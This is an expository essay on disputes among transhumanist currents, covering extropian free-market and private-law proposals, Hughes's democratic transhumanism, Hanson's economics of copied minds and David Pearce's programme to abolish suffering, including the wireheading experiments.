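# Disagreements among transhumanist currents on life extension, the governance of technology and superintelligence

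## What transhumanists share, and the currents they divide into

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. These limits include ageing, death, the capacity of human memory and intellect, and the range of moods and sensations that a human brain can produce. Most political argument takes them as given, assuming that human nature stays the same while tools improve, customs shift, and wealth grows or is redistributed. In *What is Transhumanism?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) identified this as the assumption that transhumanists reject.

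Transhumanists agree on little else. Their disagreements matter outside the movement partly because influential people have listened to them. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology associates many of the most powerful people at companies such as Google, PayPal and SpaceX with transhumanism.

### Definitions

Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California, gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense in a 1990 essay. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, quotes the essay's definition of transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to "guide us towards a posthuman condition". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More gives a tighter definition that he also dates to 1990, in which transhumanists seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human form through science and technology, guided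 by life-promoting values.

The tighter version concerns intelligent life, a broader category than humanity. Max More was thinking of people who transform themselves, but his words would also fit machines that people build and that then continue without them. He also did not say who should get the technology. Bostrom (2003) did so in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, writing that the movement favours "making widely available" the technologies that would eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. The phrase adds a political commitment that the 1990 definition lacks.

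Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* ranks the movement's commitments. The single core value is the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms, meaning ways of living and thinking that present human biology rules out. This exploration requires global security, technological progress and wide access. The derived values include life extension, individual choice over enhancement, and concern for the well-being of all sentient beings.

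Critics think such definitions are too modest. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that calling transhumanism a study of promises and dangers underplays its adherents' faith that enhancement will do more good than harm. On this view, an inquiry that found the dangers greater would contradict the ideology. Max More partly concedes the point. He writes that nobody can think radical transformation is both possible and desirable while also believing that we are doomed to disaster, so transhumanism requires some optimism. But he denies that transhumanists think progress is inevitable or safe.

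A few terms recur in all the disputes. A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed those any present human can reach. It could be a biological human after many cumulative improvements, a human mind that runs on a computer, or a wholly artificial intelligence. Bostrom warns that the word does not imply that humans have died out. Enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise a person's abilities above the normal range, whereas ordinary medicine aims to cure disease. Morphological freedom is the freedom to change one's own body. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) includes changes to abilities, weight, gender and racial characteristics in this freedom.

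Cryonics is the storage of legally dead people in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, in the hope that future medicine will repair and revive them, which nobody can do yet. Bostrom calls a cryonics contract "far short of a survival guarantee", but adds that burial and cremation offer no chance. Mind uploading is the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer, for instance by scanning the brain's connections in fine detail and running the same computations electronically. Philosophers dispute whether the person would survive the transfer. According to More, most transhumanists hold that a self needs some physical medium, but not necessarily a biological one.

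### Origins

Transhumanist ideas are older than the movement. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley published a short essay called "Transhumanism", in which he pictured "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He never developed this into a philosophy, and Max More maintains that the later movement coined the word independently, years before the essay came to light. Robert Ettinger argued in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) that people could have another chance at life if they arranged to be frozen at the point of death, and his *Man into Superman* (1972) discussed other transformations. FM-2030, a futurist born F. M. Esfandiary who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s, used "transhuman" as shorthand for "transitional human", a person whose technology and habits pointed towards posthumanity. His signs of such a person included plastic surgery, a globetrotting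 life and the rejection of traditional family values, though Nick Bostrom could not see why plastic surgery should bring anyone closer to becoming posthuman. Separate groups for cryonics, life extension and space colonisation formed in the 1970s and 1980s without a common worldview. One began to develop after More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988.

### The currents

Bostrom names seven currents and says they are not always sharply distinct. Four of them have a programme for the world. Extropianism, which Max More founded in 1988 and set out in his Extropian Principles, aims at continual self-transformation in an open, decentralised society. Democratic transhumanism, Hughes's own current, aims to secure the right to use enhancement and to spread its benefits equally through democratic government. The Hedonistic Imperative, named after a 1995 manifesto by the British philosopher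 David Pearce, aims to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Singularitarianism aims to ensure that the first intelligence greater than ours has good ethics. It is named after the singularity, a conjectured point at which minds that can improve their own design set off change too fast for humans to follow. This would probably produce a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

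The other three are closer to activities. Theoretical transhumanism aims to work out, with tools such as economics and game theory, what future technologies could do and where they might lead. It contributed to the later disagreements, since Bostrom classed his own paper on the ways humanity might go extinct as theoretical transhumanism. Salon transhumanism is a network of people who like to discuss these matters for hours, and its aim is good conversation. Transhumanism in arts and culture aims to inspire creative work and bring the ideas to a wider audience.

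One person can hold several of these positions at once. In *Transhumanism*, Hank Pellissier (2015) used a pie chart to describe himself as 44% a follower of Pearce's current, 22% a "survivalist" who puts personal survival and longevity first, 22% a democratic transhumanist and 12% a singularitarian. He added that he was certainly an extropian too. A colleague, Didier Coeurnelle, told him that all transhumanists, as far as he knew, favoured life extension and were therefore survivalists. That is probably why Bostrom's list has no separate heading for survivalism.

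Three of the four programmes differ mainly in which values from Bostrom's ranking they emphasise. Extropians stress technological progress, democratic transhumanists wide access, and singularitarians global security. Pearce departs further from the ranking, because he puts the abolition of suffering first, while Bostrom lists concern for sentient beings among the derived values. This is a disagreement about ends, so better evidence about what technology can do would not settle it. According to More, the movement's ethics divide in the same way. Many transhumanists since the extropians have based their morality on virtue, while others judge by consequences, Pearce most radically.

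### Hughes's map of political opinion

Hughes drew a political map that shows why people who want the same technologies can still be opponents. It starts from two axes that, in his account, organised party politics in industrial countries in the 20th century. On the economic axis, progressives favour the welfare state, trade unions, redistribution and the regulation of business, and conservatives oppose them. On the cultural axis, progressives are secular and cosmopolitan and support civil liberties and minority rights, while conservatives tend to be nationalist or religious and oppose sexual freedom and women's equality. A person's view on one issue predicts their views on other issues along the same axis, but is a poor predictor of their views on the other axis. Libertarians, for example, are progressive on culture and conservative on economics.

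Hughes argued in 2002 that disputes over biotechnology were adding a third axis, which he called biopolitics. Transhumanists are at one end, and bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to extend human capacities or alter human nature, are at the other. *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (Hughes 2009) lists the disputes that separate them: who has a right to life, how far people may control reproduction, whether to prevent disability and enhance ability, how long people should live, and who may alter the brain. In the dispute over the right to life, transhumanists base rights on being an intelligent person, human or not, while bioconservatives base them on being human.

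Four groups fall on the map as follows.

| Group | Cultural axis | Economic axis | Biopolitical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians of the 1990s | progressive | conservative | transhumanist |
| Democratic transhumanists | progressive | progressive | transhumanist |
| Left bioconservatives | progressive | progressive | bioconservative |
| Right bioconservatives | conservative | conservative | bioconservative |

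Suppose a company develops a drug that slows ageing. An extropian would let adults buy it and leave supply and price to the market. A democratic transhumanist would want a public regulator to test it and national health insurance to pay for it. A left bioconservative would expect the rich to get it first and society to grow more unequal. A right bioconservative would object that human life has a natural length. The extropian and the democratic transhumanist both want the drug to exist, but the democratic transhumanist has more in common with the left bioconservative on who should pay for medicine in general.

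The extropians are "conservative" only in the narrow sense that they prefer markets to redistribution, and it was Hughes, a rival, who classed them that way. He also reports that by 2000 Max More was arguing that extropianism was not libertarian and could suit several kinds of liberal society.

It remains doubtful whether the third axis is real. As early evidence for it, Hughes cited a petition by the activist Jeremy Rifkin. More than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists signed it, implicitly endorsing a Republican-backed bill to criminalise medical research on embryos. But when supporters of the research contacted the signers, many did not know they had endorsed the bill, so the petition is weak evidence of a new alliance. Dale Carrico, a Berkeley lecturer and prominent advocate of the term "technoprogressive", rejected the idea of a separate biopolitical axis altogether.

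In *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, Hughes (2020) largely gave up the idea that attitudes to technology form a separate political axis. He now thought they had become part of the cultural axis, and that education explained much of the difference between people. In one 2018 survey, 38% of Americans with postgraduate education felt that automation had helped workers in general, against 19% of those without a college degree. He still found the three axes useful for placing intellectuals, and most disputes among transhumanists are between intellectuals. The idea of a separate axis still appears in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, which describes a new vertical axis that crosses left and right, with techno-utopians and early transhumanist thinkers on the "up wing".

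### The common opponent

Transhumanists of all currents name the bioconservatives as their opponents. The best known in the early 2000s were Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, and Francis Fukuyama, who sat on it. Kass held that repugnance at some uses of biotechnology can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Fukuyama feared that enhancement could destroy the shared human nature on which, in his view, equal rights rest. Jeremy Rifkin attacked biotechnology from the left, as a product of capitalism and hubris.

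Transhumanists who disagree about economics still share an opposition to bioconservatives. In *Trans-Human Expressway*, the reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason called Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* wrongheaded, yet predicted, much as Hughes had, that the century's chief ideological divide would run between transhumanists and bioconservatives. In Betterhumans' *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005), a hostile reviewer described Hughes as an evangelist for a "materialist quasi-religion". Bostrom had already granted part of this charge, writing that transhumanism might serve some of the functions of a religion. But he noted that transhumanists rely on science and engineering for what believers expect from supernatural powers.

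### Four questions that divide the currents

The oldest dispute is over how to treat death. Every current wants longer lives, but they differ on how urgent it is to defeat ageing and what risks that would justify. Bostrom notes that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies that might have made them posthuman, and concludes that, other things being equal, development should go as fast as possible. But global security is also one of his conditions, and the fastest route to longer lives may not be safe.

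All transhumanists defend personal choice in enhancement, but they disagree about whether markets or democratic states should control its safety, price and access. According to More, many and perhaps most transhumanists were broadly libertarian until the end of the 1990s, and liberal democrats later became just as well recognised. He adds that only the liberal democrats are likely to favour a world government, which in one scenario a superintelligent machine might run.

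Pearce and the extropians disagree about whether happiness is the goal. Pearce wants a world without suffering, in which genetic design secures everyone's well-being. More sees transhumanism as continual improvement with no final state. He denies that transhumanists seek utopia, but allows that Pearce may be the exception.

The remaining question is whether a superintelligence would be friendly. Bostrom called it "paramount" to find out how to make the arrival of such a mind benefit rather than harm humans. He also expected superintelligences to take over scientific and technological work. This links the question to the one about death, because a superintelligence might either cure ageing or kill the people waiting for a cure.

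## 1988 to 2002: extropians, free markets and self-transformation

Max More was born Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. He took up life extension there and, according to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company. He then moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate and changed his surname to express a goal, which Hughes quotes as "always to improve, never to be static". There he teamed up with a fellow graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. Bell coined the word "extropy" in January 1988, according to the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*. The word is a metaphor for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth, and was intended as the opposite of entropy.

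The two men published 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in the late summer of 1988. They started an email list in 1991 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and the institute held its first conference in 1994. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, but most extropians knew one another only through the list. The Observer (1995) reported that they had their own T-shirts, handshake and greeting, "Upward and Outward!" They also ran the list on market lines. Goertzel could use it free for 30 days and then had to pay an annual subscription, which he had never seen on another list.

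### The five principles

More kept rewriting *The Extropian Principles*. In a 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, extropians seek "personal power" along with intelligence and wisdom. By version 2.6 (More, 1996), he had changed "personal power" to "effectiveness". Each of the five principles in that version had consequences for policy.

Boundless Expansion meant seeking an unlimited lifespan, greater intelligence and a future in space, and removing political, cultural and biological limits. Its clearest policy consequence was for the environment. More denied that resources set a fixed limit to growth, arguing that market prices encourage people to conserve, find substitutes and invent. He wanted a "market-mediated environmentalism" and saw no need for anyone to restrain growth.

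Self-Transformation meant continually improving one's own body, mind and character, partly by experiment. More wanted each person to weigh the risks of such experiments and accept the outcome without blaming others. This left no role for an agency that decides which treatments are safe enough to sell. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) had already called for abolishing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the rules on genetic self-modification, and for a constitutional right to modify oneself.

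Dynamic Optimism was the expectation that effort would succeed. More contrasted it with pessimism and also with faith, by which he meant waiting for God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve human problems. Extropians were supposed to build support for research and be the first to use the results.

Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome inherited limits and eventually merging with machines. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but opposed holding them back. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, later argued that biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics were too dangerous to develop at all. Reason's *Live from Extro-5*, a report from the institute's 2001 conference, says that nothing could have annoyed extropians as much as this argument.

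The fifth principle, Spontaneous Order, was the most political. It favoured voluntary, decentralised cooperation over central command. Max More listed democracy alongside tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as systems people were leaving behind on the way to "a polycentric system of distributed power".

### Why markets rather than states

A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises when many independent parts follow common rules and nobody designs the result. More took the idea largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and his examples include languages, living species and markets. The opposite of a spontaneous order is a constructed order, such as a car or the legal structure of a company.

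More argues that markets use knowledge that planners cannot fully gather. A constructed order can be no more complex than its designers can grasp, and an economy is far more complex than that. The knowledge it depends on is scattered among millions of people, and some of it is tacit, so a skilled producer may be unable to explain what she does. Official statistics arrive late, and officials then revise them. Prices avoid this problem because they respond to what each buyer and seller knows, and anyone can act on a price without knowing the reasons for it.

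Max More then applied this reasoning to human enhancement. He thought that if people try many different changes to their bodies and minds, constrained only by a duty not to interfere with others, they will discover things that a central authority would miss. He also argued that a market serves no single goal, so people who disagree about what a posthuman should be can all use it. Governments had failed at planning industry, and he expected them to do no better at planning enhancement.

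The argument works well against a ministry that would choose one path for everybody. It is much weaker against a regulator that only keeps some products off the market, because a regulator needs to know far less than a planner. It can ban a drug that destroys the liver without understanding the whole economy. More himself thought planned orders had their place. In a 1996 message to the list, he added that spontaneous orders are not all good, and that the right mix of the two was "a fascinating question". If so, we cannot tell from the theory alone who should test a new drug.

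### Privately produced law

Markets need law, since people cannot trade what they do not securely own, but More left open whether a state had to supply it. In the same issue of the magazine, Bell (1991) argued in *Privately Produced Law* that competing private courts could do so. He drew on several libertarian writers, above all the economist David Friedman, who had claimed in *The Machinery of Freedom* that "systems of law would be produced for profit on the open market" (quoted in Reason's *The God of the Machinery*). Friedman expected such courts to protect individual rights because he thought people would pay more to be left alone than others would pay to push them around.

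Bell's procedure is easy to apply to enhancement, though he did not discuss the subject. Suppose Anna buys a memory implant from a clinic and it gives her seizures.

1. If the contract names an arbitrator, the arbitrator decides.
2. If it does not, Anna and the clinic can still agree on a private court. One court might treat her consent as a complete defence, while another might hold sellers liable for risks they hid. Both parties must accept the court, and in choosing it they choose the law.
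3. If the clinic refuses to appear, Anna's legal insurer pays her for her losses and takes over her claim. It arranges a hearing with the clinic's insurer. If the clinic loses, its premiums soar or it loses its cover, and other insurers hear about it through a shared credit bureau.
4. If the clinic has no insurer, Anna's own premiums rise, because she was careless in dealing with it. Her insurer pursues the clinic's owner directly or sells the claim to a private police agency or a bounty hunter. They can seize his assets, take part of his wages or, at worst, put him in a workhouse until he has paid.

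No official ever asks whether the implant should have been on sale. Safety depends on the fear of paying compensation and on insurers' reluctance to cover reckless clinics.

Bell cited arbitration as evidence that private law was workable. The American Arbitration Association took on 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980, and in a 1999 follow-up Bell put the figure for 1995 at 62,423. He reported an objection by the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner that private judges depend on state courts to back up their decisions. He thought the history of the law merchant, the customary law of medieval traders, answered it. The growth in arbitration cannot settle the matter, since it took place while state courts still backed up arbitrators' decisions.

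Other extropians were less confident. Greg Burch, the institute's vice president, recommended Friedman's work to newcomers but conceded, in *Re: Why Libertarianism is not mistaken*, that the idea was "pretty much a purely theoretical construct". Extropians tried out competing legal codes among themselves, but the experiment did not go very well, according to the *Cyphernomicon*, a compendium on cryptography and politics.

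### Harms to people who never consented

The harder cases involve people who, unlike Anna, did not accept a risk. Suppose she has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. The cyclist has no contract with her, but his insurer can claim against hers, much as happens now. This works as long as he has insurance and someone can trace the harm to her.

It works badly when a microbe escapes from a home laboratory and infects a million people. Few victims could prove where their infection came from. The damage would far exceed what the owner or insurer could pay, and compensation cannot help those who died. Bell's best reply is that insurers might well demand precautions beforehand. But an insurer that can lose no more than its own assets will not charge for the full harm of a catastrophe, and an owner who expects to be ruined even with insurance may not buy it.

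More's general answer was that consistent property rights would make people pay for the costs they impose on others. Goertzel reports that More repeatedly argued that people pollute the air because nobody owns it. An owner of air could sue a polluter. But it is hard to see what anyone could own that would give them a timely legal claim against an epidemic.

Children are another problem, because a child whose parents chose a harmful modification never agreed to it and could not have insured against it. Max More wanted parents to decide their children's genetic makeup with no government control. He did want property rights that would make parents answerable for the social costs of having children, but those would protect other people, not the child.

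A system where customers pay for the laws they want is also a danger to the extropians themselves, because a majority can pay for laws against what it hates. In *Re: Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) told the list that some liberties might become "prohibitively expensive" if most people despised them. The liberty to use an unpopular enhancement could easily be one of these, so private law would not guarantee the freedom that extropians most wanted from it.

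Robin Hanson, an economist and regular contributor to extropian debates, worried instead that private law firms might combine and become tyrants. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* he suggested a compromise in which courts and enforcement would be private, but a central government would stop the firms from colluding, which the market would not do, and perhaps defend the country.

### Death as a personal enemy

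Extropians thought individuals should fight death themselves. Max More called it absurd to accept "natural" limits to life meekly, and his principles support research into ageing. But he mostly told extropians to follow new research, try methods of improving their own bodies and brains, and prepare for a time when medicine could do better. The reading list included a guide to smart drugs.

Cryonics was the extropians' backup, which More called an interim measure. They had a word, "cryocrastination", for putting it off. A cryonics contract needed no public programme. Most customers took out life insurance that paid the storage company when they died, as the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle explained in *Cryonics story text*, a 2001 news report. He thought the premium might be only $200 a year for a healthy person. By then, about 90 people were in storage in the United States.

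In this account the state is mainly an obstacle. More blamed the FDA's restrictions for many thousands of premature deaths a year, but he did not estimate how many deaths its testing prevented, so his figure cannot show that abolition would save lives. He also opposed any rule that would make people choose between having a child and receiving longevity treatment. He thought longer lives would make people behave better, because those who expect to deal with one another for centuries have more reason to cooperate.

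The last step was uploading, which would let a person with backup copies survive the destruction of any one body. That person could also run many copies at once, which raised questions about work and population that cryonics had not.

### Hanson on copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy a brain into a computer before they learned to build an intelligent machine from scratch. They would need a scan of the brain and a good model of its small parts, such as single cells. They would not need to understand how the whole brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works.

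Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. She has no strong feelings about having copies of herself, but will agree to one if its life would be worth living. A copy needs no childhood or training and can start work at once, paying for its hardware with a loan. If a copy needs at least $20,000 a year to find life worthwhile and the loan costs $5,000 a year, she will agree to copies as long as lawyers earn more than $25,000. If they earn $100,000 at first, she keeps copying, the supply of lawyers grows, and pay drops towards $25,000. If another upload is content with less, pay drops further. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

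In Hanson's scenario, evolution then favours uploads of capable people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. He thought these uploads would come to treat the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. He also estimated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than we do, and that billions could live in one high-rise building.

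He still thought almost everyone could gain. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, so ordinary people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and get richer. He advised readers to diversify their assets. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to the losers rather than impose a ban. He noted that, oddly, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy were counted separately. He thought delay would make things worse, because cheaper computers would make the eventual change more sudden and give the first uploads a bigger lead. He also warned against segregating uploads or treating them as property, because separated groups are more likely to revolt.

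How much a person gains depends on what they own. Someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose almost everything without the tax, and Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to arrange such deals. His scenario is also hard to reconcile with More's optimism. Every copy chooses freely, yet the resulting population is selected for willingness to work for very little. An undirected market will not necessarily preserve what its founders valued. Software has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's order of events look unlikely, but his argument about wages would apply to any worker that is cheap to copy.

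### The critics and the revised principles

Outside critics attacked the extropians' character as much as their economics. Hughes reports that Paulina Borsook, a contributor to Wired, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She later wrote *Cyberselfish*, a book about libertarianism in the technology industry. In *Escape Velocity* (1996), Mark Dery used "body-loathing" to describe people who want to escape the "meat puppet".

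Dery's charge fits the hope of uploading better than the rest of the programme. Max More expected most people to keep a roughly human form for the foreseeable future, with stronger muscles, tougher skulls and better organs. Borsook's charge is harder to dismiss. The 1996 principles recommend benevolence towards everyone who respects extropians' rights, but they contain no duty to help people who cannot afford enhancement. Goertzel, who sympathised with much of the movement, found the same gap. He once suggested on the list that compassion was a universal ethical value, and got "a bit of flaming" and some rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended rational selfishness. He thought it plausible, though wrong, that wealth from unrestricted technology would trickle down to the poor, but he was bothered by how little extropians considered whether it would. Hans Moravec, a roboticist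 whom many of them admired, had told Dery that the social effects of robots were "largely irrelevant".

More responded with version 3.0 of the principles. Hughes dates it to 2000 and links it to the critics and to the less libertarian transhumanists then organising in Europe. However, the text has a 1998 copyright notice, and More was already working on it in August 1996. That was the year before Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association, which tolerated a wider range of politics. Pressure from Europe can therefore explain only part of the change.

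In the new version of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a term associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, and added self-direction and rational thinking as principles. He no longer listed democracy among the systems that people are outgrowing, and ruled out only theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian systems for extropians. He endorsed the rule of law, called law and government means to happiness and progress, and declined to treat any economic structure as an end in itself. He also changed the "market-mediated" environmentalism of 1996 to "non-coercive" environmentalism.

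He answered the charge of selfishness by appealing to self-direction, which requires people to be clear about their own values, control their impulses and respect other people's choices. He called freedom without responsibility "an adolescent's demand for license". But he described benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, and denied that it obliged anyone to sacrifice their interests. Borsook could still have replied that, under his view, nobody was obliged to help a person too poor to buy an enhancement.

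More kept the argument about knowledge and still rejected coercive control by experts. He also kept, word for word, the sentence calling coercion unacceptable even for the "good of the whole" or to protect people from themselves. That principle rules out compulsory safety approval for enhancements, and probably taxes to fund them, even when a democracy votes for both. Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* and Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* stayed among the first ten recommended books, and in a 2002 poll most participants on the list still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

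By then some extropians had decided that they needed politics. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and Max More's wife, announced the Progress Action Coalition, which was to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against groups that opposed them. Hughes expected that running real campaigns would weaken the extropians' anarchism, because anyone who defends science in politics soon has to deal with how much of it the state supports.

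## 1995 onward: ending suffering and the dispute over wireheading

Extropians expected longer lives, greater intelligence and more wealth to make people better off, but David Pearce doubted that these would make them much happier. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed using biotechnology to replace suffering with lifelong well-being in every creature that can feel. He later challenged other transhumanists directly in *The Abolitionist Project* (Pearce, 2007), imagining that they got everything they had asked for, including eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence. He saw no evidence that their lives would feel significantly better on average than those of hunter-gatherers unless they also changed the brain's reward system.

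### The argument

Pearce's case runs roughly as follows.

1. Suffering, whether physical or mental, depends on mechanisms in the brain. They evolved because they made animals behave in ways that spread their genes.
2. These mechanisms keep each person's mood near a partly inherited set-point. Good luck and social reform lift it only for a while, a pattern that psychologists call the hedonic treadmill.
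3. Biotechnology can change the mechanisms. It can also preserve the useful work that pain does, because an animal can learn from the difference between better and worse feelings even if both are pleasant.
4. Agony is bad for whoever feels it, and nothing makes my agony matter more than that of another person or animal.
5. Anyone who could prevent suffering and does not is partly responsible for it.
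6. So once we can abolish suffering in all sentient animals, we have a duty to do it.

Pearce overstates how fully people adapt to changes in their circumstances, an effect known as the hedonic treadmill. He cites studies suggesting that people are typically no unhappier six months after an accident that leaves them quadriplegic than they were before it. But in the best-known study, published in 1978 by Philip Brickman and colleagues, 29 people with paralysis rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 in a comparison group. Lottery winners in that study were not significantly happier than the comparison group, but a much larger Swedish study in 2020 found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives years later. These findings don't defeat Pearce's argument, which needs only the weaker claim that better circumstances will never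 eliminate suffering.

Pearce's moral argument starts with agony, such as toothache, which he says takes priority over art, friendship and everything else we value while we are feeling it. Because no time or place is special in physics, he thinks we should treat similar suffering anywhere as equally urgent. This is most convincing for extreme pain. But Pearce also wants to abolish boredom, jealousy and petty disappointment. These do not override everything else even for the person who feels them, so someone could accept a duty to end agony without accepting a duty to end boredom.

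Pearce is a negative utilitarian: he gives reducing suffering moral priority over increasing happiness. The strict form of this ethic has a well-known problem, which is that painlessly killing every living thing would also end suffering. Pearce rejects such measures, and in 2026 he said he talks so much about bliss partly to make clear that he wants paradise, not oblivion. Strict negative utilitarianism, however, gives no reason to prefer paradise.

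### From antidepressants to redesigned ecosystems

The programme starts with drugs. In the early 1950s, doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid, and within weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy. Most had not been depressed, and according to Pearce they did not need ever larger doses. He wanted better drugs that, like iproniazid, took weeks to work, because people binge on drugs that reward them at once, as nicotine does in about seven seconds. He thought crack cocaine would be a far smaller problem if its rush came ten days late. But he regarded all drugs as a stopgap, since few people would want to medicate every child from birth.

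The next step is to choose embryos. Parents who use IVF can already test embryos for some inherited diseases, and Pearce expects them to select for temperament as well. Germline editing comes after that. It changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. Pearce takes as his model the small minority of "hyperthymic" people, who are nearly always very happy without being manic. He suggests giving everyone the gene variants that make them this way, perhaps in multiple copies.

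He expects this to happen without a campaign, because most parents would rather have a happy child than an anxious one. He admits the argument is not decisive. Many parents are highly ambitious for their children, and if people stop ageing, governments may have to control reproduction.

Animals come last. For farm animals, Pearce relies on meat grown from cells, which he expects to become cheaper and tastier than ordinary meat. His plans for wild animals have changed. In 1995 he would have let cats and other predators die out, comparing them to psychopaths and Nazis. By the time of his interview with Vallinder (2011), he preferred to keep the species and "reprogram" them to stop killing. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he stresses that ending predation alone would make things worse, because herbivores would multiply and starve. He would therefore combine it with contraception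 for whole species and with gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. He wants to try all this first in artificial biospheres. The German philosopher Richard David Precht told him that reprogrammed carnivores might turn out as uninterested in sex as the giant panda.

Pearce thinks most people are weakly benevolent and will pay to reduce suffering if it costs them little. Shoppers will choose free-range eggs over battery eggs if they cost a penny more, but many won't if the difference is 20 pence. He therefore hopes that technology will make helping wild animals very cheap. In 1995 he predicted that the last unpleasant experience on Earth would occur before the year 4000, and that it might be a minor pain in some marine invertebrate.

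### Electrodes in rats and people

Many people who hear of this programme think of a rat with a wire in its head. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, working at McGill University in Montreal, put electrodes into the brains of 15 rats and placed each rat in a box with a lever that sent a weak current to the electrode when pressed. One rat, with its electrode in the septal area, averaged 742 presses an hour with the current on and almost none with it off. Rates were much higher in later experiments. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on Pearce's website, puts the maximum at about 10,000 an hour and adds that rats would cross a powerfully electrified grid to reach the lever. Rats worked hard to avoid stimulation in some other regions and were indifferent to it in most of the outer brain.

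Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward system directly, whatever else is happening in a person's life. A few people have come close. The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, gave patients buttons to stimulate their own brains. One man with narcolepsy reported in 1963 that a button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. He pressed it frantically but never reached one. In 1972 Heath and a colleague described another man, whom they were trying to "cure" of homosexuality. He pressed up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when they disconnected him. In a case published in 1986, a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

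None of these people was healthy to begin with. *Wirehead Hedonism* claims that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively, and *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* mentions experiments in which depressed patients did so only while they were depressed. There are too few cases to know how a healthy person would react.

It is also unclear how much pleasure the lever-pressers felt. Many neuroscientists now distinguish "wanting", the urge to get something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Dopamine seems to drive wanting, while pleasure depends more on the brain's natural opioids. The man who pressed frantically for an orgasm that never came fits this distinction well. Pearce takes the rats' persistence as evidence that pure pleasure never becomes boring, but the rats may have kept pressing because they could not stop wanting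 the stimulation, whether or not they enjoyed it.

The distinction also matters for his own plans. In 1995 he proposed multiplying the reward system's dopamine cells, which he put at only 30,000 to 40,000, as a crude first ingredient in increasing the capacity for well-being a hundredfold. If dopamine mainly produces wanting, this might have given people enormous cravings. Even then he wrote that dopamine was not a magic pleasure molecule and that other systems needed changing too. By 2011 he was looking for pleasure in small "hedonic hotspots" elsewhere in the reward system.

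### Gradients of bliss

Pearce does not want humanity to become wireheads. A wirehead feels equally good whatever happens, so its feelings carry no information about the world. He instead proposes gradients of bliss, a motivation system in which well-being still rises and falls with events but never drops below a high floor. In his 2025 posts, he imagines that human experience now ranges from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, and might in future range from +70 to +100.

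Suppose a violinist called Ruth fails an audition. The table uses Pearce's ranges, but the scores within them and the wirehead's constant +100 are invented for illustration.

| Event | Ruth today | Ruth with a raised floor | Ruth as a wirehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rehearsal | +2 | +88 | +100 |
| Failed audition | −6 | +74 | +100 |
| Mastering the passage she misplayed | +5 | +95 | +100 |

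With a raised floor, Ruth still feels worse after the audition than before it. The drop draws her attention to what went wrong and gives her a reason to practise. As a wirehead she has no such reason, because failure and success feel the same.

Pearce thinks the objection that +74 would become the new misery confuses less pleasure with pain. The lesser of two delights does not hurt, just as the lesser of two evils is not enjoyable. He has also compared life with a higher minimum level of well-being to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

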